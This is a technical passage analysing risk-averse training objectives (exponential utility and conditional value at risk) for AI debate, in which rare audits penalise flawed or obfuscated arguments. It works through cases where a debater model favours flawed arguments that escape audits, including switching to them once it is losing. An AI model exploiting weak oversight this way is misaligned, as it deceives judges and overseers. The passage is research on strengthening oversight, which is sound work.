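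Replacing H makes a great difference for debate, because a debate may run to thousands of words, but its length does not enter the exponent if the only reward comes at the end. The exponent depends instead on the difference between the best and worst reward, which is 1 + F. With β at 1 and an audit rate of 1%, the matching penalty F is 2.14 and the factor e^(β(1 + F)) is about 23. At an audit rate of 0.1%, the matching penalty is 4.4 and the factor is about 222. The factor therefore rises roughly tenfold when audits become ten times rarer, as one would expect if the debater has to wait longer for each catch.

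A risk-neutral debater with a large explicit penalty needs as many debates as a risk-averse one to learn that a flawed argument is risky enough to avoid. With a penalty of 19, the standard deviation of the flawed argument's reward is about ten times the gap of 0.2. For the risk-averse debater, with β = 1 and a penalty of 2.14, the standard deviation after the transformation is 0.81, which is also about ten times the transformed gap.

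These are worst-case results about small problems with a finite list of states and actions. They show that some problems are this hard, but not how fast a language model will learn from a policy gradient. They are still a reason not to raise β just as a precaution. With F held at 2.14, raising β from 1 to 3 increases the worst-case factor from 23 to more than 12,000.

### When the exponential comes after a limit

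The best argument for exponential utility is that adjusting one parameter, β, is easier than tuning several penalties separately. Suppose that auditors grade flaws as minor, serious or severe, with penalties of 1, 2 and 3. If training deters flaws too little, the developer can raise β, which increases all three effective penalties, the severe one most. This is only a convenience, though, since the developer could put the same formula in the reward function.

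A limit on rewards is a stronger reason to use exponential utility instead of a larger penalty. Suppose the training software clips every reward below −5. At an audit rate of 1%, it then cannot deter a risk-neutral debater, which needs a penalty of 19. A penalty of 5 is enough with a β of about 0.35 if the software applies the exponential after clipping. If it applies the exponential first, it clips the transformed penalty as well. Even when applied after clipping, exponential utility works by bypassing the limit, so a developer who introduced the limit to prevent very large updates will get them again.

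Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation is a limit of this kind, and it holds the caught argument in the example at −3.75. TAP, the method of Dong and colleagues, standardises the rewards first and then applies the exponential, with a β of 2 in this notation. They chose this order because the effect of β on raw rewards depends on how much the rewards in a group differ. As a model's outputs become more alike, those differences shrink and the method approaches ordinary average-reward training, whereas standardising keeps the differences on one scale. This order also lets the exponential move the caught argument in the debate example from −3.75 to about −14.9.

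Dong and colleagues tested whether a larger penalty could replace their method, TAP. They trained agents on tasks where acting without a check usually works but occasionally does irreversible harm. After ordinary standardised training, the Qwen3-8B model caused harm in 99.7% of the episodes that contained a hazard. Making the penalties eight times larger reduced this only to 94.3%, while TAP reduced it to 66.5%. They conclude that the objective has to change, rather than the size of the penalty.

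That seems right for training that standardises rewards. But standardisation discards the size of the penalty, and they accept that a larger penalty could change the result on raw rewards. Their ablation does not test a larger penalty without standardisation, and that comparison would show whether exponential utility adds anything.

When TAP is applied to the audited debater, the eight flawed arguments in a group are pushed up by a total of 7.7 if none is caught, and down by about 8 if any is. At an audit rate of 1%, there are about twelve groups without a catch for each group with one, so training still favours flawed arguments. TAP would begin to deter them at an audit rate of about 8%, half the roughly 16% that ordinary standardised training would need however large the penalty. Leaving out the standardisation and setting the penalty to 19 would lower the required rate to 1%, but would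 also produce the jolts.

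## Conditional value at risk and the effective audit rate

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages reward over only the worst share α of debates, where α is the *risk level*, whereas exponential utility gives every debate some weight in training. At α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average. As α shrinks toward zero, CVaR approaches the worst possible reward, so a smaller α means more risk aversion. Because CVaR violates independence, it may not reduce to a reward schedule.

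### Averaging the worst outcomes

Suppose ten equally likely debates have rewards of −2, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1. The average reward is 0.34. At α = 20%, CVaR is the average of the two worst rewards, −2 and 0, which is −1. At α = 10%, it is −2. At α = 25%, it covers the two worst debates and half of the third, so it is (−2 + 0 + 0.1)/2.5 = −0.76.

The *α-quantile* is the lowest reward r such that at least a share α of debates earn r or less. It is the reward at which the worst share α ends. In the example, it is 0 at α = 20% and 0.2 at α = 25%.

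Many papers, including *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022), define CVaR as the average of all rewards at or below the quantile. This equals the average over the worst fraction of outcomes when rewards vary continuously, but the two can differ when only a few rewards are possible. In an example from *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions* (Oliveira, 2026), a loss is 50 with probability 5%, 10 with probability 15%, and otherwise 0. The worst tenth of outcomes consists of all the 50s and a third of the 10s, and it averages 30. Averaging every loss of 10 or more gives only 20.

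The error from averaging all outcomes at or below the quantile is worse with audits. If the audit rate is 1% and the penalty is 5, the 5% quantile of a flawed argument's reward is 1, the reward for escaping. Every outcome is at or below 1, so this shortcut gives the ordinary average, 0.94, which includes no risk aversion. The exact CVaR is (0.01 × (−5) + 0.04 × 1)/0.05 = −0.2. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) avoided this problem in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* by assuming that the distribution has no jumps. A later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, dropped that assumption.

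### Audits that count 1/α times

Let a flawed argument earn g if it escapes and −F if an audit catches it, which happens with probability p. If p is at most α, the worst share α contains all the caught debates and, to fill it up, a share α − p of debates that escaped. So

CVaR = [−pF + (α − p)g]/α = g − (p/α)(F + g).

The ordinary average is g − p(F + g). Conditional value at risk differs only in using p/α in place of p, so a flawed argument is worth what it would be on average if audits were 1/α times as frequent. At α = 5%, a 1% audit rate has the effect of a 20% rate.

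In the running example, a flawed argument earns 1 unless it is caught, and a sound one always earns 0.8. The penalty at which the two tie depends on α as follows.

| Risk level (α) | Effective audit rate | Penalty needed (F) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (risk-neutral) | 1% | 19 |
| 50% | 2% | 9 |
| 20% | 5% | 3 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 5% | 20% | 0 |

A penalty of 0 means that a caught argument scores the same as a lost debate. At α = 5%, taking away the win is enough, because one audit cancels an advantage of (F + g)/α = 20, the same as for a risk-neutral debater with a penalty of 19.

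The factor of 1/α is easier to see in another definition of CVaR. Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, describe CVaR as the average outcome under the least favourable change of probabilities, when no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely as it really is. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, call 1/α a "perturbation budget". For an audited debater, the least favourable change uses this budget to raise the probability of being caught.

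The same multiplication appears in research on human and animal decisions. In *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) consider an agent with a 5% chance of dying before it can collect a reward. At α = 10%, the agent considers only the worst 10% of outcomes. Death makes up half of these, so its probability counts as 50%. They note that this multiplication holds only while the chance of dying is smaller than α.

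Once the audit rate p reaches α, every debate in the worst α share has been caught, and CVaR is −F. The effective audit rate is then 100%, so with real audits at 1%, neither lowering α from 1% to 0.1% nor raising the audit rate adds anything. A flaw that audits catch 2% of the time gives the same CVaR as one they catch 60% of the time. A developer who chooses a very small α as a precaution may therefore lose information about how often audits catch each flaw.

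This limit assumes that every catch carries the same penalty. Greenberg and colleagues use a maze in which a guard watches the shortcut in 20% of episodes and imposes a random penalty, exponentially distributed with a mean of 32 points. At α = 5%, the worst outcomes of the shortcut are the quarter of encounters with the guard that have the largest penalties, which average about 76 points. So if auditors grade flaws by severity, a risk level below the audit rate still has an effect, because it shifts weight toward the most severe flaws.

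### The penalty that does the same

If a sound argument earns a sure s, the risk-averse objective ranks it at least equal to a flawed one when

(p/α)(F + g) ≥ g − s.

For average reward with a penalty of F′, the condition is p(F′ + g) ≥ g − s. The two are the same when

F′ + g = (F + g)/α.

With F = 0, g = 1 and α = 5%, the matching penalty F′ is 19, and with F = 5 it is 119. The formula includes neither the audit rate nor the reward of the sound argument, so a developer can calculate F′ without knowing either. F′ depends on g, the reward the flawed argument would have earned, but the judge has already scored the debate by the time an audit overturns the verdict, so the training script can calculate the right penalty for each catch.

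CVaR training matches a fixed larger penalty only under two conditions. First, the audit rate p must be at most α. Above α, the effective audit rate stays at 100%, and the matching penalty becomes (F + g)/p − g, which changes with p. Second, the sound argument's reward must be certain. If sound arguments sometimes lose, CVaR magnifies those losses too, while a larger penalty for caught flaws does not affect them.

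When both conditions hold, a larger penalty can replace CVaR in choosing between a debater that always writes flawed arguments and one that always writes sound ones. This result is weaker than the one for exponential utility, where the two training problems were identical. CVaR and a larger penalty are not equivalent for a debater that writes both kinds of argument, as debaters usually do partway through training.

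### A cap that moves with the debater

Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula for CVaR that does not require working out the quantile first. They wrote it for losses. For rewards, as Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give it, CVaR is the maximum over η of

η − E[(η − R)₊]/α,

where R is the reward, E is the average over debates, and (η − R)₊ is the amount by which R falls short of a threshold η, or zero if it doesn't fall short. The maximum is at the quantile. In the ten-debate example with α = 20%, a threshold of −1 gives −1.5, a threshold of 0 gives −1 and a threshold of 0.4 gives −1.1, so the maximum is −1, as before.

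In this form, CVaR multiplies every shortfall below the threshold by 1/α, which acts like a larger penalty. It adds nothing for reward above the threshold, which acts like a cap on the reward for winning.

While η stays fixed, only the cap affects which arguments training favours. The expression is then a constant plus 1/α times the average of min(R, η), and multiplying by 1/α only changes the size of the training step. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on this fact. The multiplication does matter when comparing debaters whose thresholds differ, as in the comparison of all-flawed with all-sound debaters.

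The threshold depends on what the debater currently writes. In the running example, with α = 5% and a penalty of 1, suppose that half of the debater's arguments on some question are flawed. Audits catch a flawed argument in only 0.5% of its debates, and the half with sound arguments earn 0.8, so the 5% quantile is 0.8. With the reward capped at 0.8, a flawed argument that escapes earns no more than a sound one, and one that is caught earns less, so any chance of being caught makes sound arguments the better choice. A risk-neutral debater with the same penalty would still favour flawed arguments, because its expected loss from audits is smaller than the 0.2 advantage that the cap removes.

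The threshold changes when fewer than about 4% of the arguments are sound. The sound arguments and the caught flawed ones then make up less than 5% of outcomes, so the quantile rises to 1 and the cap no longer removes anything. A sound argument's reward of 0.8 now counts among the worst 5% of outcomes, and training favours flawed arguments unless the penalty is at least 19, as in average-reward training.

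| Share of flawed arguments | Average reward | CVaR at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 96% | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.60 |

The all-sound debater has the highest CVaR, as the effective audit rate predicts. But if an all-flawed debater starts to write a few sound arguments, its CVaR drops from 0.60 to 0.46 before it can rise to 0.80. A policy gradient moves in small steps, so it would push this debater back to flawed arguments. Below about 96% flawed, the gradient pushes toward sound arguments instead. At α = 50% this turning point would be at about 51%, so under mild risk aversion the gradient would push many more debaters toward flawed arguments.

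Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that one can optimise a decision and its threshold together, and that there are no false peaks of this kind if the loss is convex in the decision, as it is for a portfolio of shares. An investor who holds half of each of two shares gets a blend of the two returns every month, but a debater that writes flawed arguments half the time gets one result or the other in each debate, so the guarantee against false peaks doesn't cover it.

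The matching fixed penalty does not create this trap. At α = 5% and F = 1, the penalty is 39, and a flawed argument earns an average reward of 0.6 regardless of how many of the debater's other arguments are flawed. Average-reward training would therefore favour sound arguments from any starting point, but it would also be subject to the jolts that large penalties cause.

The "no substitute" premise is partly true for CVaR, because CVaR sets its cap from the debater's own rewards and no fixed penalty can reproduce a cap that changes with the debater. A developer could set a cap of 0.8 by hand, which would also work from any starting point, but this requires knowing what a sound argument earns on each question. Setting the cap from the debater's rewards is convenient when the debater already writes a reasonable number of sound arguments, but harmful when it writes almost none.

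The cap also leaves many debaters tied on CVaR. Rigter and colleagues show that several policies can share the best CVaR but have different averages, and they propose choosing the one with the best average. That rule is sensible for their navigation problems but risky here. With α at 5% and F at 0, the all-flawed and all-sound debaters both have a CVaR of 0.8, and the rule would pick the all-flawed one because its average is higher. A developer who breaks ties this way should set the penalty somewhat above the threshold.

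### One tail for each question, or one for all

So far the worst share has come from debates on a single question. A developer can also pool debates on many questions and take the worst share of the pool, which changes what training favours.

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) pools responses across prompts. The method generates one response to each prompt in a batch, ranks the responses by reward and trains on the lowest. Liu and colleagues instead learn a separate threshold for each prompt. They write the earlier method's objective with a separate tail for each prompt, although the method's algorithm ranks responses to different prompts against one another.

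*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) proves that the pooled CVaR of reward is never higher than the average of the separate CVaRs, and that the two are equal if rewards have the same distribution on every question. The proof uses the formula with η. Each question can have its own best threshold when the tails are separate, but all questions must share one threshold when they are pooled.

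The main effect for a debater is that hard questions fill the tail. Suppose that on one question in ten, a sound argument earns only 0.3 and a flawed one earns 0.5 unless caught, while on the other questions they earn 0.8 and 1, as before. Let α be 5% and the audit rate 1%.

If the debater writes sound arguments everywhere, the worst 5% of all debates are on hard questions and the threshold is 0.3. This makes the cap so low on easy questions that the debater gains nothing from a flawed argument and loses whenever one is caught. Pooling therefore deters flawed arguments on easy questions even without a penalty.

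On hard questions, pooling instead weakens deterrence. The worst 5% of all debates is half of the hard ones, so on those questions the objective behaves like CVaR at α = 50%, and the effective audit rate is 2% instead of 20%. A debater that writes only flawed arguments on hard questions then outscores one that writes only sound arguments unless the penalty is at least 9.5. A penalty of 0.5 would be enough if the tail were computed separately for each question. Deterrence is especially important on hard questions because obfuscated arguments are most useful when an honest case is hard to make.

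Mandi and colleagues pool outcomes across situations because they see only one outcome in each. Their example is an ambulance dispatcher who learns how long the journeys took this morning, but not how long they might have taken on another morning with the same forecast. A debate trainer can generate several arguments on each question, and usually does, so it can either pool across questions or treat each question separately.

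They also pool regret instead of the outcome. Regret is the gap between a decision's outcome and the best outcome available in that situation, so a situation does not enter the tail just because every option in it is bad. Regret works less well for audits. When nobody audits a debate, the best available reward is the 1 that a flawed argument would have earned, so a sound argument that earns 0.8 would have a regret of 0.2. Separate tails seem better for deterrence, provided the trainer can sample enough arguments on each question to find the worst ones.

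### Whole debates or single turns

If a debater earns rewards in several turns, CVaR can apply to the total or to each turn. The per-turn calculation starts at the last turn, replaces its uncertain reward with the CVaR of that reward, adds the result to the previous turn's reward, and repeats this back to the first turn.

Applying CVaR at each step and applying it to the total can lead to opposite conclusions. Gagne and Dayan describe a chain of four steps, each worth +1 with probability 90% and −1 otherwise. At α = 10%, the worst tenth of outcomes at each step is −1, so the step-by-step CVaR of the chain is −4. A total of −4 requires four losses in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The worst tenth of totals averages about 0.88, because a loss at one step usually comes with gains at the others.

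Whole-run CVaR can also be more cautious than step-by-step CVaR. Suppose an agent earns 1 only if it survives two steps, with a 5% chance of dying at each. At α = 10%, step-by-step CVaR treats each 5% risk as 50% and gives a value of 0.25. Over the whole run, the chance of dying is 9.75%, so deaths make up nearly all of the worst 10% of outcomes and the value is only 0.025. The same reasoning applies when each turn of a debate is audited separately and a single catch ends the debate, so whole-debate CVaR deters more strongly in that case.

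Whole-debate CVaR has its own difficulty, because the best action at a given point can depend on how the debate has gone. Ordinary reinforcement learning always has a best policy that depends only on the current state. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that such a policy may not exist under CVaR.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives a small example. An agent receives 2 with probability 90%, and otherwise must choose between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 90% and −2 with probability 10%. Viewed from the start, the outcomes of this choice are exactly the worst tenth of all outcomes, so CVaR at α = 10% is their average. The gamble averages 0.7, so the best plan is to take it. But if the agent recalculates CVaR at α = 10% when it reaches the choice, the worst tenth of the gamble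 is −2, so it takes the sure 0 instead.

To keep to its original plan, the agent has to change its risk level as it goes. When the agent reaches the second choice, α rises from 10% to 100%, which makes it risk-neutral. This is because the bad luck has already happened and every outcome still possible is in the tail.

The formula with η gives the same result. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, explain that once η is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary average-reward problem with a single reward at the end, equal to minus the shortfall of its total below η. To solve it, the agent must keep track of what it has earned so far. If every total it can still reach is below η, each extra point reduces the shortfall by one point, so the agent maximises its average total.

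This weakens deterrence just when an audited debater is losing. Suppose a debate has two rounds, each with its own reward and a 1% chance of an audit, and let F be 5 and α be 5%. A sound argument earns 0.8, except in 2% of first rounds, when the judge wrongly gives it 0. A debater that argues soundly in both rounds nearly always totals 1.6, which is the threshold.

After a normal first round, a second sound argument is better because it brings the total to 1.6, while a flawed one would get no credit for a total above 1.6 and might lower it to −4.2. After a first round that earned 0, the best possible total is 1, so only the average matters, and with a penalty of 5 a flawed argument has the higher average. The best plan under CVaR is therefore to argue soundly in the first round and switch to a flawed argument only if that round earned 0. This plan has a CVaR of about 1.34, compared with 1.28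 for arguing soundly throughout.

A single reward at the end of the debate does not remove the problem if the debater can tell from the transcript that it is losing. Once the opponent has refuted the debater's main point, most of the debater's remaining possible outcomes may be in the worst 5%, and its incentives then move toward those of a risk-neutral debater.

Applying a fixed α at every turn would prevent this switch, but it would bring back the exaggerated caution of the four-step chain. Adjusting the risk level along the way is also difficult. Godbout and Durand recount that much later work relied on a 2015 method for doing this, until other researchers showed in 2023 that it fails to find the best policy on some problems. Godbout and Durand proved that on some problems no single policy of this kind is best for every starting risk level, and they recommend training for one chosen level.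 The difficulty disappears if the debater writes its whole argument at once and receives one reward for it, because whole-debate and single-turn CVaR are then the same.

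## Learning from the tail when audits are rare

At a risk level α of 5%, conditional value at risk gives a 1% audit rate the effect of a 20% rate. But training uses only an estimate of this objective, computed from the latest batch of debates. The discovery premise is that such batches contain enough caught arguments to learn from.

### What the tail-only gradient contains

Most CVaR training uses an estimator that Aviv Tamar, Yonatan Glassner and Shie Mannor derived in 2015. The debater writes N arguments, and training moves its parameters in the direction

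(1/(αN)) Σ 1[Rᵢ ≤ q̂] (Rᵢ − q̂) ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Here Rᵢ is the reward in debate i and q̂ is the α-quantile of the rewards in the batch. The term 1[Rᵢ ≤ q̂] equals 1 if the debate is in the worst share α and 0 otherwise, so only debates in that tail contribute to the sum. The term Rᵢ − q̂ is how far the reward falls short of the threshold, and it is never positive. As before, ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the direction that makes the argument more likely, so the update makes each argument in the tail less likely, in proportion to its shortfall. Dividing by αN averages over the tail. An update of this kind is a *tail-only gradient*. It makes good arguments more likely only indirectly, because the probabilities have to sum to one.

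Suppose a batch has 512 debates, α is 5% and the audit rate p is 0.1%. The tail then holds about 26 debates. Auditors check about one debate every two batches on average, and about 60% of batches contain no audit. An audit can catch a flaw only if the argument it checks is flawed. If half of the arguments are flawed, 77% of batches contain no catch.

Ordinary defeats fill the rest of the tail, and training on them can favor flawed arguments. Suppose the reward is the share of eight votes from the judge, and that 6% of sound arguments and 2% of flawed ones get no votes. With 256 arguments of each kind, about 15 sound and 5 flawed arguments get a reward of 0. If the next worst arguments get one vote each, the threshold q̂ is 0.125. Each argument without a vote then has a weight of −0.125, and the rest of the tail, at the threshold, has a weight of 0. In a batch without a catch, training therefore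 pushes sound arguments down three times as hard as flawed ones.

A catch can make up for the extra defeats of sound arguments. With a penalty F of 9, a caught argument has a weight of −9.125, as much as 73 defeats, and a catch occurs about once every four batches. Averaged over many batches, training then favours sound arguments. With a penalty below about 5, the extra defeats would outweigh the catches and training would favour flawed arguments.

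The estimator also needs large groups. If a developer computes a separate tail for each question and samples sixteen arguments per question, the estimator gives no update at α = 5%. The lowest of the sixteen rewards already makes up more than 5% of the group, so it is the threshold, and no reward falls below it. A question needs more than twenty arguments before any of them can have weight.

### The comparison at equal deterrence

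In the running example, with an audit rate of 0.1% and α = 5%, an all-flawed debater and an all-sound one tie when the penalty is 9. The matching risk-neutral penalty F′ is 199. The two learners can then train on the same batch of 512 debates, half of them flawed.

| | Tail-only, F = 9 | Risk-neutral, F′ = 199 |
|---|---|---|
| Debates that can affect an update | about 26 | 512 |
| Weight of one caught argument | −0.38 | −0.39 |
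| Batches without a catch | 77% | 77% |

Dividing by αN instead of N multiplies the caught argument's shortfall by 20, which is roughly what the larger penalty does, so the argument has almost the same weight under either method. The large training updates that caught arguments cause are therefore about the same size and equally frequent.

The noise is the same for a more general reason. If the debater writes n flawed arguments, audits catch np of them on average, where p is the audit rate. The total push against flawed arguments is proportional to np and its noise is proportional to √(np), so the ratio of push to noise is about √(np). Multiplying the loss from each catch by 20 or by 1,000 scales both equally, so the ratio doesn't depend on the penalty or the risk level. A push twice as large as the noise requires about four catches, or about 4,000 flawed arguments at an audit rate of 0.1%.

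Reweighting can make a catch count for more only if the batch contains one. Otherwise, the rewards are the same as they would be without audits.

A tail-only learner discards the other 95% of the data. Greenberg and colleagues put the loss of sample efficiency at a factor of 1/α. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reaches the same figure for the gradient because, although shrinking the tail does not by itself shrink the true gradient, only αN of the N sampled trajectories contribute to the estimate. A developer would have to run 10,240 debates to have 512 in the tail, and at a fixed audit rate that also means 20 times as many audits.

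The discarded debates are mostly ones the debater won, and they contain much of what it could learn about arguing well. A risk-neutral learner with a penalty of 199 uses these debates, but it also drifts toward flawed arguments in every batch where audits catch nothing. In the running example, the tail-only learner does not change in those batches, because the threshold caps the reward of every argument at 0.8. This advantage depends on sound arguments never losing. Once the tail includes ordinary defeats, as in the example with votes, the tail-only learner drifts too.

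### Blindness to success

Sometimes the tail contains nothing to learn from. Greenberg and colleagues say a policy has a *tail barrier* of width β if the worst share β of its outcomes all earn the same reward. If β is larger than α, the threshold q̂ normally equals that reward. Every outcome in the tail then has a shortfall of zero, every better outcome is outside the tail, and the gradient vanishes. Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success*, since the learner may be producing excellent outcomes that have no effect on the update.

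Chance could still end it. If a batch happened to contain very few of the worst outcomes, q̂ would rise above the barrier and the gradient would return. Greenberg and colleagues proved that the probability of this happening at any point in n updates is at most

n · e^(−2N(β − α)²),

where N is the batch size. With 400 episodes per batch, α = 5% and β = 25%, the chance of escape within a million updates is below one in ten million. An average batch would have 100 episodes in the barrier, and escape requires a batch with about 20 or fewer. A zero gradient also leaves the policy unchanged, so the next batch faces the same odds. Common optimisers carry over part of earlier updates as momentum, which keeps the policy moving a little, but in their experiments this was not enough to get past the barrier.

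Earlier convergence proofs missed the problem because they assumed that rewards vary continuously. Debate rewards often do not. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a debater that loses more than 5% of its debates has a threshold of 0 at α = 5%. Wins are outside the tail and defeats have a shortfall of zero, so only caught arguments have any weight. If audits catch a share c of all its debates, and c is less than α, then

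CVaR = −cF/α.

The win rate no longer affects the score unless it exceeds 95%. With an audit rate of 0.1% and a penalty of 9, a debater that wins 90% of its debates with flawed arguments scores about −0.18. One that wins 90% with sound arguments scores 0, and so does one that loses every debate with sound arguments. The objective deters flawed arguments, and nothing offsets the penalties for being caught, but a debater below the 95% threshold has no reason to make a good case. In self-play, where one model argues both sides, half of all rewards are defeats, so the model never reaches that threshold.

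Vote shares lower the barrier but don't remove it, because the threshold is 0 again if more than 5% of arguments get no votes from the judge.

### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated blindness in the maze described earlier, where a guard sometimes deducts points for using the shortcut. An agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, for up to 32 steps. The guard's deduction averages 6.4 points per trip, which is less than the agent loses by taking the detour, so the shortcut has the higher average reward. At α = 5%, the longer route is better.

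The guard resembles an audit because it appears at random, regardless of what the agent expects, and penalises only agents that took the shortcut.

The standard tail-only learner trained for 250 updates on batches of 400 episodes. At the start, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the shortcut and 10% by the long path. As the learner discovered the guard and moved away from the shortcut, the share of long-path episodes rose to as much as half of a batch. But none of these episodes was ever among the worst 5%, so none entered an update. In most updates, all the worst episodes had reached neither the guard nor the target and had earned exactly −32, which made the gradient zero. At one stage the barrier was 90% wide. The trained agent avoided the guard but never learned to reach the target. The equivalent debater would stop writing flawed arguments without learning to write convincing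 sound ones.

By the theorem, larger batches make escape less likely. Starting from an agent already trained on average reward does not help either, because that agent has learned the shortcut.

The maze experiment provides little evidence about learning when bad outcomes are scarce, because the guard appears in 20% of episodes. That is four times the risk level and 200 times an audit rate of 0.1%. At the start of training, an average batch contained more than 50 encounters with the guard. At that audit rate, a debater that wrote flawed arguments in 70% of 400 debates would be caught about 0.3 times on average. The tail-only learner failed in the maze even with plenty of bad outcomes to learn from, so rare audits would add a second difficulty to the one it already had.

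### Lower bounds on learning from the tail

Better algorithms can remove blindness, but some of the cost of tail learning is unavoidable. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, considered a learner that repeatedly chooses among A options. They measured its regret in CVaR over K rounds and proved that for every algorithm there is a problem on which this regret is at least a constant times

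√(AK/α).

Without risk aversion, the bound is √(AK). Risk aversion at α = 5% therefore makes the regret about 4.5 times as large, and reaching the same average regret takes 20 times as many rounds.

Their proof uses win-or-lose rewards. Suppose one option wins 95% of the time and another 96%. At α = 5%, the first has a CVaR of 0 because its tail consists entirely of losses. A fifth of the second option's tail consists of wins, so its CVaR is 0.2. The difference of one percentage point in the win rate becomes a large difference in the objective, but it is no easier to detect. Each option needs about 860 trials before the difference in win rate equals its standard error. For a risk-neutral learner, a gap of 0.2 in the objective could come from win rates of 50% and 70%, and each option would need only about 12 trials to reach the same threshold.

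Wang and colleagues also gave an algorithm that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. For problems with several steps, their algorithm matches the corresponding bound only if total rewards vary continuously, and a fixed penalty for caught arguments violates that condition.

The problem is worse when CVaR applies at every step. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved that regret can then grow with 1/√w as well as 1/√α, where w is the probability of reaching the rarest reachable state. Their hard case is a chain of states in which the learner usually leaves the chain at each state and only occasionally moves on to the next. At the end of the chain it chooses between actions, some of which are slightly more likely to end badly. If the chain has four states and the chance of moving on is 10%, only one episode in a thousand reaches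 that choice. But step-by-step CVaR gives most weight to the bad branch at every state, which here is moving on, so the value of the whole policy depends mainly on a choice the learner rarely practises. In a debate with several turns, the end of the chain could be the rare position in which the opponent has almost located the flaw.

Du and colleagues also studied the limit as α goes to zero, where only the worst possible outcome counts. The objective no longer depends on how often an outcome occurs, so the learner only has to find out which outcomes are possible. A single catch would then be enough to rule out an argument, however rare audits are. But a learner that has seen no catch cannot distinguish rare audits from absent ones, and the lower bound for this limit grows as one over the smallest transition probability. For an audit rate of 0.1%, that is a factor of 1,000.

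Like the bounds for exponential utility, these are worst-case results about small problems. A language model can generalise from one caught argument to similar ones, so it might need fewer catches. But it would generalise just as well under a risk-neutral objective.

### Remedies that recover the discarded data

Greenberg and colleagues' first remedy is to introduce risk aversion gradually. Training starts with α at 100% and lowers it linearly to its target over the first 80% of the updates. While α is high, no barrier can be wider than it, so good episodes enter the updates. In the maze, this schedule alone was not enough. The learner encountered the long path but learned to take the shortcut, which is better on average, and it kept taking the shortcut when α fell.

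An audited debater would have the same trouble. At an audit rate of 0.1%, a risk-neutral learner (α at 100%) needs a penalty of 199, so training with a penalty of 9 favours flawed arguments. As α falls, training turns toward sound arguments only if they make up a larger share of the debater's output than the current α, because the cap drops to 0.8 only then. If just 2% of the debater's arguments are sound when α reaches 5%, it stays with flawed ones. The developer could set the penalty to 199 for the early phase, but risk aversion was supposed to make that penalty unnecessary.

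Return capping, from Mead and colleagues, keeps every episode and replaces any reward above a cap C with C. They proved that if C equals the α-quantile of the best CVaR policy, maximising the average capped reward finds a policy with the best CVaR. The right cap is unknown, so the method starts from a guess and moves the cap part of the way toward the current policy's quantile after each update. It also keeps the cap from falling below a floor to prevent blindness, because bad and mediocre outcomes still receive different rewards when the cap is above the barrier.

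Mead and colleagues tested return capping on a harder version of the Guarded Maze, in which every step subtracts a point, with no limit on the total. All six runs with return capping found the long path, while none of the six runs with the standard tail-only gradient reached the target. A third method applied the tail-only idea to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update, and two of its six runs found the long path. The results of return capping depended heavily on the floor. When they set it to the theoretically correct cap, the maze agents settled on the shortcut, and a much lower floor worked better. They suggest that a low cap makes the agent indifferent to the length of its path at first, so that it explores more.

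In a win-or-lose debate, return capping brings the win rate back into the objective. If the floor is 0.5, a win counts as 0.5, a defeat as 0 and a catch as −F. Doubling all three gives 1, 0 and −2F, so this is equivalent to ordinary average-reward training with twice the penalty. With more than two ordinary rewards, the cap can have an effect that a larger penalty cannot, but the training signal against flawed arguments still comes only from catches, and √(np) limits it as before.

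A different approach is to mix two policies. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, observed that a cautious agent often needs to act differently from a risk-neutral one in only a few situations. In their maze, almost every move along the safe path is also what a risk-neutral agent would do from the same square, and the important difference is at the start. Their agent acts according to

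π(a | s) = w(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a | s),

where a is an action, s is the current state, πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and w(s) is the probability of using the adjustable one. The tail-only gradient trains π′ and w. Except in the maze, where they supplied πⁿ ready-made, the risk-neutral part learned from a store of all past episodes, so no data went to waste. On two simulated walking robots, the standard method stayed near its starting point, and the mixture learned to walk away from the region with random rewards.

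Mead and colleagues found a case where this fails. In a game of landing a spacecraft, they made the right side of the landing area more rewarding on average but much riskier, so the two policies had to behave in opposite ways. The mixture learned just the risk-neutral behaviour. Debate looks more like this case. With a penalty of 9, the risk-neutral part would be skilled at writing flawed arguments, and the adjustable part would have to override it on the central question of what to argue. The two would still share many skills, such as reading a question and setting out a case.

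The newest of these methods, by Luo and Delage, adds quantile gradients. CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α, so training on a weighted sum of CVaR and that average leaves the objective unchanged, but training can use every episode to learn the second term. A network predicts the quantiles of future reward in each state, and training favours actions whose results exceed the predicted quantile.

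They compared the remedies on three tasks with ten runs each, updating after every 20 episodes. In the maze, at α = 10%, the standard method failed again. Return capping earned high rewards but did not always choose the safe path, even with the correct cap. The quantile method learned the safe path quickly and reliably. It also had the highest CVaR on the other two tasks, the spacecraft and a balancing pendulum. It is still not known whether its quantile updates always converge.

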